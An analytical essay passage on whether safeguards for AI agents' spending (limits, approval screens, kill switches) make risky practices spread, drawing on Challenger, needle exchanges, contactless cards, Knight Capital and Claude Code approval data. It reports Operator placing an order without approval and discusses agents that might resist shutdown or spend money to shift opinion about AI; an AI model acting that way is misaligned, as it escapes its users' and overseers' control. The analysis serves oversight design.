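Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists reject the first premise because safety might improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety always depends on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect safety requires great precision, which causing damage does not. Even if AI were equally good at protecting and harming people, the harm would sometimes outweigh the protection, and the later that happened, the greater the damage would be.

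Mitigators accept that the climber will fall and want to put a net under her. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the people who build nets are fallible too, that nobody can undo a death, and that many forms of mitigation also delay the first failure. They make an exception for measures like handles fixed to the rock, which could help the climber both avoid a fall and slow one.

Holists say we should look beyond the first failure. If a terrorist plans to bomb a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village, saving it makes the first successful attack larger, but you should obviously still save it. Cappelen and colleagues agree about this case but doubt that AI resembles it, since nobody can be sure that the later disasters are coming, and a small early one might help prevent them. Other holists hope that people will learn from a serious first failure. The reply to them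 is that if chalk makes one climb end worse, it makes every climb end worse.

Cappelen and colleagues do not discuss payments, and the following extension to rising spending limits is not theirs. Suppose a user gives an agent a limit of $100 a year, raises it by a fixed percentage after each year without a failure, and returns it to $100 after a failure, which costs the whole limit. Without a fraud filter the agent has a 50% chance of failing in any year, and with one it has a 25% chance. If *p* is the chance of failure and *g* is the factor by which the limit grows (1.1 for a 10% rise), the average loss per failure is

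$100 × *p* / (1 − *g*(1 − *p*)),

as long as *g*(1 − *p*) is less than 1. The average loss per year is *p* times that amount.

| Yearly rise in limit | Loss per failure, no filter | Loss per failure, with filter | Loss per year, no filter | Loss per year, with filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $100 | $100 | $50 | $25 |
| 10% | $111 | $143 | $56 | $36 |
| 20% | $125 | $250 | $62.50 | $62.50 |
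| 30% | $143 | $1,000 | $71 | $250 |

If the limit rises at all, the filter makes the average failure larger, as the argument implies, but it also makes failures half as common. With a 10% rise, the user still loses about a third less each year. The filter's benefit disappears at 20%, and at 30% the user would be better off without it. The $1,000 figure is an average pushed up by a few long runs without a failure. More than half of the first failures would happen within three years, while the limit would be no more than $169.

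The 10% row also shows a gap in the answer to people who hope to learn from failure. Each climb can end in a worse fall while the climber loses less overall, because she falls less often. A lower total loss doesn't help if a single fall could end humanity, so the argument is stronger for the catastrophes that Cappelen and colleagues have in mind than for shopping. In this example, the filter is like the climber's chalk, which makes falls rarer, and the spending limit is like a short rope, which makes them less severe. The limit stops protecting the user only because the user keeps raising it, so for payments, a ceiling that the user can't raise would remove most of the problem.

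### Small failures that nobody minds

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold could damage the O-rings, the rubber seals that kept hot gas inside the booster rockets. They had advised against launching below 53°F, but the temperature at liftoff was 36°F.

Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA had a clear decision-making procedure and had consistently followed it, though she had expected to find that managers had broken the rules. When engineers saw problems with the seals after earlier flights, they made repairs, such as adding heat-resistant putty. The shuttle kept coming back, so NASA came to treat the problem as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the **normalization of deviance**. Times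 Higher Education quotes her as saying that the apparent violations were "actions completely consistent with NASA rules".

The pattern recurred in 2003, when a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch and the shuttle broke up on its return. Foam had come loose on earlier flights. CAIB, the board that investigated the accident, found that managers had come to define these losses as an acceptable part of missions and a maintenance matter, although the losses violated the shuttle's design requirements. Vaughan quotes the programme's manager as saying "We were comfortable with it" about the foam a few days after the accident.

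Suppose a firm's agent sometimes pays an invoice of around $40 twice. The suppliers return the money, and after a dozen cases the accounts staff treat double payments as routine. Then the agent pays a $90,000 invoice twice, and the supplier goes bankrupt before returning the extra payment. For the objection to hold, people must notice the small failures, suffer no harm from them, and base each decision on what they tolerated before, and the same fault must be able to cause a large loss eventually. A spending limit can contribute to this process by keeping failures too small to seem worth investigating.

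Willison (2025) raised a related worry while discussing an essay in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger applies Vaughan's idea to AI. Willison asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection without a headline-grabbing case of it causing real economic harm. Lobstar Wilde's loss made headlines two months later, but according to its creator, the loss did not involve prompt injection.

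A firm's own records could refute the claim if they showed that staff traced each double payment to its cause and fixed it, or lowered the agent's limit until they had. Small failures would then serve the same purpose as near-misses in aviation, which safety programmes record so that crews can avoid future incidents.

Vaughan's work gives only limited support to an objection to safeguards. Production pressure, poor communication and a run of successful flights led NASA to misjudge the risk, and an organisation can have all of these without any spending limits. Challenger is famous because it ended in disaster, while the many organisations that tolerate small defects for decades without losing anything important get little attention. Removing the limit wouldn't help the firm, since its first double payment might then be the $90,000 one. The firm would do better to keep the limit and investigate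 the $40 mistakes.

### From whether to how

A parliamentary committee might spend a week debating whether agents should have daily limits of $100 or $500 and how long companies should keep records, without ever asking whether an agent should hold private keys at all. Members who had doubts about the whole idea might become experts in its details. This would be an effect of safeguards only if the members had been willing to consider a ban, the question of whether to allow the practice was still open, and the discussion of limits displaced it.

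Hartzog and colleagues see this pattern in data protection law, which relies heavily on procedures such as consent forms and warrants. A company that follows the procedure can claim to respect privacy while collecting more and more data. They cite James Rule and others, who argued in 1980 that the standard data protection principles made record-keeping more efficient and made it seem morally acceptable, while doing little to limit it. Hartzog and colleagues therefore want to ban the most dangerous kinds of surveillance outright, even those that have some uses. Green similarly predicts that better oversight of government algorithms will make it harder for critics to argue that an agency shouldn't use them at all.

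Their own examples suggest that the effect isn't overwhelming. Portland, San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville all banned some uses of facial recognition, even though US privacy law was already full of procedures. Someone could test the claim for payments by comparing places that adopted detailed rules for agents with places that did not. If legislators in both considered bans equally often, the rules would not be crowding out the question of whether to allow agent payments at all.

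Defenders can also reply that moving on to details is sometimes progress. If agents will get money whatever anyone decides, debating whether they should have it wastes time. The questions of whether agents should have money and how much they may spend also overlap more than the objection suggests, because a limit of zero is a ban. A committee could allow approved purchases, cap delegated spending and forbid custody in the same bill.

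Green's remedy would still allow algorithms and keep human oversight, but an agency would first have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, with evidence that the people overseeing it could do the job. The public or an elected body would then have to approve before the agency could start. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology. City departments must describe what they want to use and why, and the city council can refuse.

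## Do safeguards make a risky practice spread?

Suppose 1,000 people let agents spend money, and they lose an average of $10 each a year through the agents' mistakes, or $10,000 in total. If a new spending limit cuts the average loss to $5 but attracts more than 1,000 new users, total losses will still rise.

More generally, suppose a safeguard removes a fraction *r* of the harm per user and makes the number of users grow by a fraction *g*. The new total is (1 + *g*)(1 − *r*) times the old one, so total harm rises only if

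*g* > *r* / (1 − *r*).

A safeguard may also lead people to trust each agent with more money. If the average sum at risk grows by a factor of *s*, and losses grow in proportion, total harm rises only if (1 + *g*)(1 − *r*)*s* is more than 1.

| Share of harm removed (*r*) | Break-even growth (*g*) | Total harm rises if users more than... | ...or, if each agent also handles twice the money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
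| 0.5 | 1 | double | grow at all |
| 0.8 | 4 | grow fivefold | grow 2.5 times |
| 0.95 | 19 | grow twentyfold | grow tenfold |

Growth in use is unlikely to cancel out the benefit of a strong safeguard, though it can easily do so when the safeguard is weak. An approval screen that prevents only 10% of the harm per user raises total harm if it increases the number of users by more than about 11%. The critics' argument is therefore strongest against safeguards that reassure people but prevent little harm.

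Only users who came because of the safeguard count towards *g*. Many of the people who began using Meta's Muse in late 2026, for instance, would presumably have started whatever the limits were. To estimate *g*, someone would have to compare actual growth with the growth that would have occurred without the safeguard.

The formula also leaves out the benefits of using agents and assumes that new users are as careful as old ones. Its most serious omission is rare losses that hit many users at once. Suppose a million users lose $10 each in an ordinary year, and about once a century a shared fault makes every agent waste $100. A safeguard cuts ordinary losses per user by 80% and triples the number of users, but doesn't prevent the shared fault. Total ordinary losses fall from $10 million a year to $6 million, and average yearly losses including the shared fault fall from $11 million to $9 million.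 But in a year when the fault occurs, it now adds $300 million in losses instead of $100 million, which might bankrupt a company that could have survived the smaller loss.

### Seat belts and helmets

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that US safety standards for new cars, which required features such as seat belts, had not reduced road deaths. He compared actual deaths with a projection from earlier trends. Fewer people in cars died than projected, but more pedestrians did, as if drivers had offset the extra protection by taking more risks.

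This study is the most famous one on risk compensation, and people often misremember it. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) cites it as a finding about mandatory seat-belt laws, but no US state required adults to wear belts until 1984. States passed those laws in different years, which later allowed a better test because researchers could compare states that had a law with states that didn't yet have one. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav did this in 2003, using data on belt use and deaths from 1983 to 1997. They found that wearing belts reduced total deaths, although by less than the government had estimated, and found no significant evidence that it made people drive more dangerously.

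The US road safety agency estimates that a lap and shoulder belt cuts the risk of death for someone in the front seat of a car by 45%. With *r* at 0.45, belted drivers would need to have about 82% more potentially fatal crashes to cancel the benefit to themselves. Nothing in the research suggests a change of that size, though people may adjust a little. In a Dutch experiment that Wiel Janssen published in 1994, people who didn't normally wear a belt drove somewhat faster after they started wearing one.

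Research on cycle helmets has had similar results. In a 2019 review of 23 studies, Mahsa Esmaeilikia and colleagues found 18 that did not support the idea that helmets make cyclists take more risks, three that did, and two with mixed results. Cautious people may be more likely to wear helmets, which would make studies that only observe cyclists underestimate any increase in risk-taking.

These studies bear on whether protected people behave worse. They say much less about whether a safeguard attracts new users.

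### Clean needles and naloxone

Opponents of needle exchanges, which give drug users sterile needles, have long predicted that the exchanges would encourage people to start injecting. That prediction is much closer to the critics' worry about agent payments.

John Watters and colleagues surveyed people who injected drugs in San Francisco from late 1986 to mid-1992, during which a syringe exchange opened there. The share who had recently started injecting fell from 3% to 1%, and the typical number of injections fell from 1.9 a day to 0.7. The study had no comparison city, so the exchange may not have caused either change, but a wave of new users should have raised the share of recent starters. Alex Wodak and Annie Cooney's 2004 review for the World Health Organization found no persuasive evidence that exchanges led people to start injecting or to inject more often.

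The exchanges also seem to reduce harm per user. In 2014, Esther Aspinall and colleagues combined 12 studies and estimated that exchanges cut HIV transmission by about a third, though the uncertainty range just included no effect. In the higher-quality studies, the reduction was 58%, and the range excluded no effect.

A 2022 study by the economist Analisa Packham is less reassuring. It looked at syringe exchanges that opened in the United States during the opioid crisis. New HIV diagnoses fell by up to 18%, but deaths and hospital admissions involving opioids rose. If Packham is right, a safeguard against one harm increased another, and counting only HIV diagnoses would have missed that increase.

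Studies of naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, disagree more sharply. Jennifer Doleac and Anita Mukherjee compared US states before and after they passed laws making naloxone easier to get. They found more opioid-related emergency visits and thefts, and no overall fall in deaths. Chandler McClellan and colleagues also compared states, and found 14% fewer overdose deaths in those with such laws and no increase in opioid misuse. The illegal opioid fentanyl was reaching different states at different times in these years, so comparisons between states can easily mislead. Studies that follow individuals avoid part of that problem. A 2022 review by Wai Chung Tse and colleagues covered seven studies of people who received naloxone and found no evidence that they used more drugs.

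On the whole, this counts against the general claim that safeguards make risky practices spread. But because of addiction, drug use probably responds less to safeguards than shopping does. Few people who want heroin hold off until they can get a cleaner needle, but someone who can easily type in their own card number may not give it to an agent until they have a reason to trust the agent with it.

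### Contactless cards

The contactless card is the nearest precedent for a new way of paying that has a spending cap. When British banks introduced contactless cards in 2007, people could pay up to £10 by tapping, without a PIN. The limit rose to £15 in 2010, £20 in 2012, £30 in 2015, £45 in 2020 and £100 in 2021. In March 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, stopped setting a limit and let payment firms choose their own.

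This looks very much like limit creep. The limit grew tenfold in 14 years, while prices in general rose by less than half, and then the regulator abolished it. The 2020 increase was a response to the pandemic, when shops wanted customers to avoid touching keypads, and not to evidence about fraud.

But fraud fell relative to spending. According to UK Finance, contactless fraud rose from about £7 million in 2016 to around £40 million in 2024, but the rate fell from 2.7p to about 1.3p for every £100 spent. Because the rate fell by 52%, by the formula, spending had to slightly more than double for total fraud to rise. Spending grew about twelvefold, and total fraud rose nearly sixfold.

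Critics could correctly cite the sixfold rise and defenders the halved rate, but neither figure shows whether contactless payments made people worse off. Most of the spending would have happened anyway, by cash or with a PIN, and thieves steal cash too. The growth also had many causes besides the limit, including mobile payments, so most of it shouldn't be counted in *g*.

The contactless limit had two advantages that an agent's limit may lack. Banks generally have to refund customers when a thief taps a stolen card, so a bank that sets its limit too high bears the losses, whereas an agent's developer may not have to pay when the agent buys the wrong thing. Losses from a stolen card are also limited, because the thief has to carry it from shop to shop and banks ask for the PIN after a run of taps, while a fault in an agent can affect a million users in an afternoon. Contactless limits rose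 a long way without disaster, but these differences make that weaker evidence about what would happen if agents' limits did the same.

### Automated trading

For decades, software has spent money in stock markets without a person's approval. By 2009, some trading firms were sending computer-generated orders straight to US exchanges under their brokers' names, without the brokers checking them first. The consulting firm Aite Group estimated that this "naked access" accounted for 38% of trading in US shares.

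In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule to end it. Any broker with access to a market had to put automatic checks between the traders and the exchange. The checks had to block orders that looked like errors or would take a customer past a preset credit limit. Brokers also had to apply such checks to their own trading.

High-speed automated trading's share of the market seems to have fallen after the rule, from 61% in 2009 to about half in 2012, according to estimates by TABB Group, another consulting firm. If rules like this helped a practice spread by making it respectable, the share should have risen. The rule probably wasn't the main reason for the fall, because share prices had become calmer and there was less profit to be made. Automated trading was also already most of the market when the rule came in, so there were few firms left for it to attract.

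The rule also didn't prevent a famous trading accident at the broker Knight Capital. On August 1, 2012, Knight started using new trading software, which a technician had copied to only seven of its eight servers. The eighth still had an old function, unused for years, which the new software switched on by mistake. That function kept sending orders without registering that earlier ones had gone through. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. It lost over $460 million, and outside investors had to rescue it within days.

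The SEC found that Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not linked the limit to any automatic control. Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013, in its first case under the 2010 rule.

Someone who knew about the rule and Knight's $2 million limit could reasonably have thought the firm was protected. This partly fits the legitimation claim, because people can mistake a safeguard on paper for one in operation. But there is no sign that the rule made Knight trade more recklessly, and Knight would probably have lost far less if it had followed the rule properly. The accident is better evidence for enforcing limits than for doing without them. The break-even formula also misses this sort of loss, since Knight's ordinary results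 would have given no warning of it.

### The "halo" around cryptocurrency

In May 2023 the Treasury Committee of the UK House of Commons raised the legitimation objection to the government's plan to regulate cryptocurrency trading as a financial service. It said the plan would lead consumers to think that trading coins such as bitcoin was safer than it was, or that they had protections they lacked, and called this a "halo" effect. The committee wanted the government to regulate this trading as gambling instead, because it thought that label matched the risk.

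The government firmly disagreed in its reply that July. It said that gambling rules would put Britain out of step with international standards, which treat crypto trading as finance, and would give the financial regulators and the Gambling Commission overlapping responsibilities. It also argued that gambling law is not designed for problems such as market manipulation or a firm losing its customers' coins. These arguments addressed which rules would work best, while the committee's worry was partly about what consumers would infer from the existence of rules. The government could therefore have been right on every point and still have created a halo.

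A survey the FCA published in 2024 partly supports the committee. About a quarter of people who owned no crypto said they would be more likely to buy it if it were regulated. Roughly a third of people wrongly thought they could complain to the FCA if something went wrong with their crypto. At the time, 12% of adults owned crypto. If all those potential buyers had bought some, ownership would have nearly tripled, and regulation would have had to cut the average owner's losses by about two-thirds to keep total losses from rising.

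However, people who say they would be more likely to buy may not do so. Ownership fell to 8% in the FCA's 2025 survey, when the industry already knew that regulation was coming. The full rules are not due to take effect until October 2027, so nobody can yet tell whether they create a halo. And if the rules remove the worst exchanges, the buyers they attract might be making a sensible choice.

### From Operator to ChatGPT Wallet

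OpenAI's rules for agent purchases are recent, but they go back far enough to check for limit creep. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (January 2025), published with Operator, the company's first web-browsing agent, listed ordering groceries and buying event tickets among the tasks the agent could do under the user's "direction and oversight". According to *Introducing Operator*, the agent should ask for approval before submitting an order. The user had to take over the browser to enter payment details and watch closely while the agent was on a financial site. OpenAI trained Operator to refuse banking transactions.

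These safeguards were mostly behaviors trained into a model, and Operator didn't always follow them. It placed a $31.43 grocery order without approval, which the AI Incident Database dates to February 7, about two weeks after the launch. When OpenAI moved Operator to a newer model that May, it tested again how often the agent asked for confirmation when it should. OpenAI reported that the rate had risen from 92% to 94%, and that the agent now asked before every financial transaction in the test.

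When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in September 2025, users had to approve each purchase by clicking "Buy" in ChatGPT and confirming the shipping and payment details, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s ‘Instant Checkout’ Lets Users Shop Via ChatGPT*. The payment token covered only that purchase. Fortune (2025) reported that the service would start with Etsy sellers in the United States and soon extend to more than a million Shopify merchants.

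ChatGPT's Instant Checkout had an approval step, limited tokens and familiar payment companies, but it hardly spread. In March 2026 Shopify's president told investors that only around a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools, and OpenAI confirmed that it was pausing its Instant Checkout plan, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026) attributed the change to "lackluster results". Even if the safeguards made people more comfortable, they evidently couldn't make up for a shortage of shops.

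ChatGPT Wallet followed in November 2026. OpenAI again required approval for every purchase and added a security check. It began with a small group of subscribers to learn from them before going further.

In 22 months, OpenAI never dropped the rule that a person must approve each purchase, and it enforced the rule better each time. In 2025, approval depended on a model asking for it, whereas the wallet gives the agent no payment token until the user has approved. Buying also takes the user less effort now, with a touch of a fingerprint sensor in the wallet where Operator required typing in a card number. Less effort may mean less attention, but this record does not show rising limits.

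OpenAI plans to give agents more freedom to spend by letting users "delegate purchases entirely to their agent". According to the statement Steele quotes, users would choose spending limits, types of purchase or time periods in advance. OpenAI promises "enhanced safeguards", but gives no date and no standard that agents would have to meet first. Wagman thinks per-purchase approval "will not last, and it shouldn't", because an agent that has to ask every time only speeds up checkout.

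Users are less likely to slide into delegation without noticing because OpenAI has been open about its plan, and anyone who reads the announcement can object now. But the plan fits the other mechanism that Hartzog and colleagues describe, in which the first step makes the next one easier. Once millions of people have put a card in the wallet and got used to paying through it, OpenAI could add delegated spending as an option in the settings. It would be much harder to persuade the same people to hand over a card and give up approval on the same day.

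### Users who stop approving each step

There are no public figures on how agent users change their spending limits over time, but there are good figures on how often programmers let an agent work without approval. In early 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, had to approve each action unless they switched this requirement off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let it run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among experienced users the figure was over 40%, reached after roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

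Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between one message from the user and the next. Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something looks wrong. That is plausible for code, which a programmer can watch and usually undo. The method works badly for payments, because interrupting an agent just after it has sent a wire transfer doesn't bring the money back.

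The comparison may also exaggerate how much individuals change. The figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have wanted to give it more freedom from the start.

Six months later, Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users accepted 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. They rejected 39% of its plans, so they could say no when the question seemed worth their attention. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to do a coding exercise and inserted one clearly dangerous command into the requests each person reviewed. Only 13.6% caught it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

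The testers were probably less careful because they were not working on their own projects, and a line of code is harder to judge than the price of a lamp. Anthropic was also making the case for its new product, an automated check that it reported blocked 89% of the same commands. In August it made this check the default in place of manual approval for most individual and team plans. Still, the decline over a session is what you would expect if frequent requests wear down people's attention.

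Suppose approval screens for payments prevented 13.6% of the harm. Total harm would still rise if the screens attracted more than 16% more users. With a check that prevented 89%, the number of users would have to grow about ninefold for total harm to rise. If approval in payments is anything like approval in coding, requiring it for every purchase could be the kind of weak but reassuring safeguard that critics should worry about most.

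The data on experienced users support only one of the five normalisation claims, limit creep, because people who spend longer with the agent remove more of its restrictions. They don't bear on legitimation, since Anthropic had no comparison group of people who never had an approval step. They don't show risk compensation, because users who grant the agent more freedom are switching off a protection rather than relying on it. Anthropic also didn't record whether these users had got used to small failures, which normalisation of deviance would require, or whether anyone had stopped asking if agents should run code at all.

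### Loosening a limit for a good reason

Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 per session to 3.3. Staff who supervised the agent less were responding to its better work. Drift would look much the same from outside, but people would loosen restrictions whether or not the results had improved.

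One way to tell them apart is to ask what evidence would have kept the limit where it was. A user who decided in January to raise an agent's limit in July only if it had made no more than one bad purchase can answer that, but one who raises it in July because nothing terrible has happened probably can't. Changes to the contactless payment limit included both kinds. The FCA had years of fraud figures when it removed the cap in 2026, but the 2020 increase was made for hygiene reasons and would have gone ahead even if fraud had been getting somewhat worse.

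The evidence also has to be strong enough for the new limit. If an agent makes 40 purchases without a mistake, its true error rate is probably below 7.5%, by the 3/*n* rule of thumb. With a cap of $50 per purchase, that leaves a possible average loss of up to $3.75 per purchase, which many people would accept. With a cap of $2,000, the same record leaves a possible average loss of up to $150. Keeping the possible loss at $3.75 under the higher cap would require about 1,600 purchases without a mistake.

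A good record under per-purchase approval is even weaker evidence, because users have already blocked some of the mistakes. Suppose users reject three of every hundred purchases their agents propose, all for good reasons, and every purchase they approve is fine. The payment record will be perfect, but if the company drops the approval step because of that record, three of every hundred purchases will be bad.

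## The reply that agents will get money anyway

Someone could agree that agent payments are risky, and even that spending limits attract new users, and still want companies to build those limits. The usual reason is that agents will get money anyway. The argument has three premises:

1. AI agents will handle money whatever any one party decides.
2. Governed access, with limits, records and someone able to cut it off, does less harm than ungoverned access.
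3. Governing access does not enlarge the practice enough to cancel that gain.

If all three premises are true, it is better to govern agents' access to money than to refuse it. This is a harm reduction argument, like the case for needle exchanges, so even people who think agent payments are reckless can accept it. The first premise doesn't specify who is deciding. The second compares governed access with ungoverned access, but for many users the alternative may be no access at all. The third depends on the break-even formula and fails most easily when the safeguards are weak.

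### Three meanings of "unavoidable"

The most modest claim is that one firm's refusal changes nothing. If Mastercard stopped issuing payment tokens for agents, a user could add a Visa card instead. This is roughly true in a competitive market, although some users wouldn't bother to switch.

A stronger claim is that even a whole industry couldn't refuse agents. If every card network turned them away, each would be tempted to accept them, because the first to do so would win all their business. Competition law also restricts agreements between rivals to keep a product off the market. But a law requiring every network to refuse agents would remove both obstacles.

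The boldest claim is that no state could prevent agents from handling money. China's crackdown on bitcoin mining is a useful comparison. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell from over 40% in spring 2021 to zero that July, but was back to about 21% by January 2022, apparently because some miners had hidden their location. The crackdown didn't end mining in China, but it roughly halved the country's share. An agent with a crypto wallet would be harder to find than a warehouse full of computers. An agent that buys groceries from a supermarket would be easier to stop, because supermarkets generally obey the law.

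Someone can easily prove the modest claim and then draw a conclusion that depends on the boldest one. For example, Mastercard alone can't stop agents from getting money, but that is weak evidence that a parliament's ban would fail.

### A kill switch in the payment system

Denton, in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, explains how governments could use payments to control agents. Denton works in the Bank of England's payments operations division, but the post appeared on the Bank's staff blog, which publishes its authors' views and not Bank policy.

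Denton starts from the problem that an agent running on cloud servers in several countries has no single off switch, and may resist attempts to shut it down. Many proposals for controlling AI focus on the advanced chips that developers need to train large models. Chips are a good point of control because officials can detect and count them and restrict who gets them, and because a few companies dominate the supply. But controls on training do less to limit a finished model, which can become much more capable when someone connects it to new tools. AI researchers call this "unhobbling".

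Money could be an especially powerful tool. An agent with money could hire people for tasks it can't do, or pay for advertisements that change what people think of AI. Denton argues that payments have the same useful properties as chips. They can be measured, and most pass through a few banks, card networks and messaging systems. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman have shown that institutions at the centre of such networks can monitor and block what passes through them. Governments already rely on this to enforce sanctions and money-laundering laws.

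If agents depend on systems such as Visa, SWIFT and Stripe, withdrawing their access could work as a "kill switch". Denton suggests five measures:

1. People would have to register any wallet that an agent controls.
2. Payment firms would manage their APIs, the interfaces through which software sends them instructions, more strictly.
3. Agents' wallets would have limits on what they could pay for, how much they could spend or how many payments they could make.
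4. Payment firms would flag unusual payments by agents and pass them on for review.
5. Authorities would have powers, prepared in advance, to deny agents service in high-risk situations.

People would remain as free as they are now to use their own money, but agents would operate under tighter rules. Denton calls this "reversible unhobbling" because authorities could withdraw the tool if agents proved dangerous, or relax the rules if the fears proved exaggerated. A central bank might hold the emergency powers where financial stability was at stake and consumer regulators might run the register, or a new authority could do both.

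The obvious gap is cryptocurrency. Denton replies that most meaningful economic activity still involves the regulated financial system. An agent with bitcoin will usually need to convert it to ordinary money, and authorities can watch the exchanges where this happens. Even decentralised networks tend to develop a few large hubs, such as exchanges and stablecoin issuers. Denton accepts that crypto may require new methods, perhaps including smart contracts that help enforce the rules. The reply works less well for harm that stays on the blockchain, like the pyramid scheme Marino and Juels imagine.

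An earlier case suggests that Denton is right about the power of payment firms. In December 2010, Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and others stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, which had published leaked US diplomatic cables. WikiLeaks said the following October that it had lost 95% of its revenue. It had begun accepting bitcoin by then, so some donations moved, but evidently not enough to make up for the loss. The case is also a warning, because the companies acted even though no court had convicted WikiLeaks of a crime.

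A kill switch for agents would be harder to use, because a bank has to know which payments come from agents. The bank could identify payments made with Visa's agent-specific tokens, but when an agent buys something by filling in a form, the purchase can look like its owner's, so cutting off the agent could also cut off the owner.

Denton's case also conflicts with the stronger claims that agents will inevitably get money. If a few institutions can withdraw agents' access to most of the economy, they could also have refused it in the first place. A defender can consistently say that no single firm can keep agents from handling money but that a regulator could still govern them. But anyone who says that no state could keep agents from handling money has to explain why the kill switch would work.

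### Telling agents apart from people

Denton draws on work by Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), whose *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes ways to identify agents. The paper compares training a model to behave well to training drivers. Roads also need traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras, and agents likewise need systems outside the model that establish who is responsible for them, shape their dealings with others and help to repair the damage they do.

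One proposal is **identity binding**, which means linking an agent to the verified identity of a person or company. The identity needn't be public. The link could work like a car's number plate, which lets the authorities find the owner after an accident. Another proposal is a separate **agent channel** into a website or payment service. If malicious instructions began spreading between agents, the service could close that channel while people kept using the normal one. Denton's kill switch needs something close to this.

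Chan and colleagues suggest attracting agents to these channels with simpler pages and fewer restrictions on how often they can make requests. They warned in 2025 that this might be urgent, because agents still struggled with websites designed for people but might soon improve. The warning looks well founded, since form-filling agents now place most of the agent orders that Forter sees, and agents that can use websites designed for people have less reason to use separate channels.

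They also propose **rollbacks**, ways to undo an agent's actions, such as reversing a payment after someone has hijacked the agent. They suggest limiting moral hazard, which Bhatia and Neuman also worry about, by making users pay an insurance premium or part of each loss.

Certificates for trustworthy agents could create false confidence. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites, and Benjamin Edelman found in 2009 that sites with a seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one, presumably because dubious sites had the most to gain from looking respectable. A register of approved agents could have the same problem. The second premise would then fail, because access that only looked governed might be no safer than access with no rules.

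Chan and colleagues expect unreliable agents and a lack of remedies to deter people with beneficial uses more than determined criminals. This supports building the infrastructure, because not building it would mostly keep out the people who cause the least trouble. But it also means good infrastructure should bring in many cautious users. The defender therefore can't base the third premise on the assumption that governance leaves the number of users unchanged.

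A system may also be hard to undo once everyone relies on it. Chan and colleagues give the example of the protocol that directs traffic between the networks that make up the internet. It lets any network claim, without proof, to know the route to any other. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider that was trying to block YouTube at home accidentally took it down worldwide, yet networks have been slow to adopt a more secure version of the protocol. Denton's emergency powers could have a similar problem. If half of all companies paid their suppliers through agents, officials could still switch the agents off but would be very reluctant to.

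### Passwords and crypto wallets

Defenders of governed access often add that a ban would push people towards something worse. Suppose 1,000 people would use an agent with a spending limit and lose an average of $10 a year each, or $10,000 in total. Under a ban, some of them give up, and the rest paste their passwords into an agent with no limit and lose $25 a year each. The ban reduces total losses if fewer than 400 people switch to the agent with no limit, and increases them if more than 400 do.

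If a fraction *d* of users switch to an alternative that does *k* times as much harm per user, a ban increases total harm only if *d* × *k* is more than 1. The alternative has to be more than twice as harmful if half the users switch, and more than ten times as harmful if a tenth do. Defenders therefore need to show both that many people would switch and that the alternative is dangerous.

Shoppers could realistically give agents their passwords instead. PYMNTS's *Meta’s Muse Tops ChatGPT as AI Agents Head for Checkout* (2026) describes AI companies' next contest as persuading shoppers to hand over their passwords, inbox and payment method. With a shopper's password, an agent can usually do everything the shopper can do on a site, including spending stored credit or changing the delivery address.

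Developers who want an agent to trade by itself could easily move to crypto wallets, but someone who can't get an agent to book a flight is more likely to book it themselves. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, expects decentralised finance to be the first testing ground for agents that trade with each other, because an agent can't simply become a customer of a regulated firm. Gong doesn't think decentralised finance is safer.

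The closest precedent is probably open banking. In the 2000s and 2010s, many budgeting apps asked customers for their online banking passwords, then logged in as them and copied the figures from the screen. Banks often couldn't tell the app from the customer. To let an app see a balance, customers had to give it access to everything else in the account. Banks warned people not to share their passwords, but millions did because they wanted the apps.

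Regulators then created an authorised route. EU rules that took effect in 2018 required banks to let licensed firms access a customer's account with the customer's consent, and Britain's competition regulator ordered the nine largest banks to build a common system for it. The customer now logs in at the bank and approves a particular kind of access. The bank gives the app a token for that access, and the customer can cancel the token without changing a password. Later rules stopped firms from logging in as the customer without identifying themselves.

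This supports the displacement argument, since people shared passwords when they had no better option. But they moved to the safer route partly because the law forced banks to offer it, required firms to get a licence and restricted the old method. An agent company that offers a secure wallet while its agent can still use passwords has provided a safer route without restricting the old one.

Open banking also grew, from about 1 million British users in January 2020 to more than 15 million by mid-2025. If the safeguards caused all of that growth, they would have had to cut harm per user by more than 93% to reduce total harm. The actual cut needed is smaller, because the 1 million excludes people who were still sharing passwords in 2020, and many later users came for new services. Still, open banking is poor evidence that governing a practice doesn't enlarge it.

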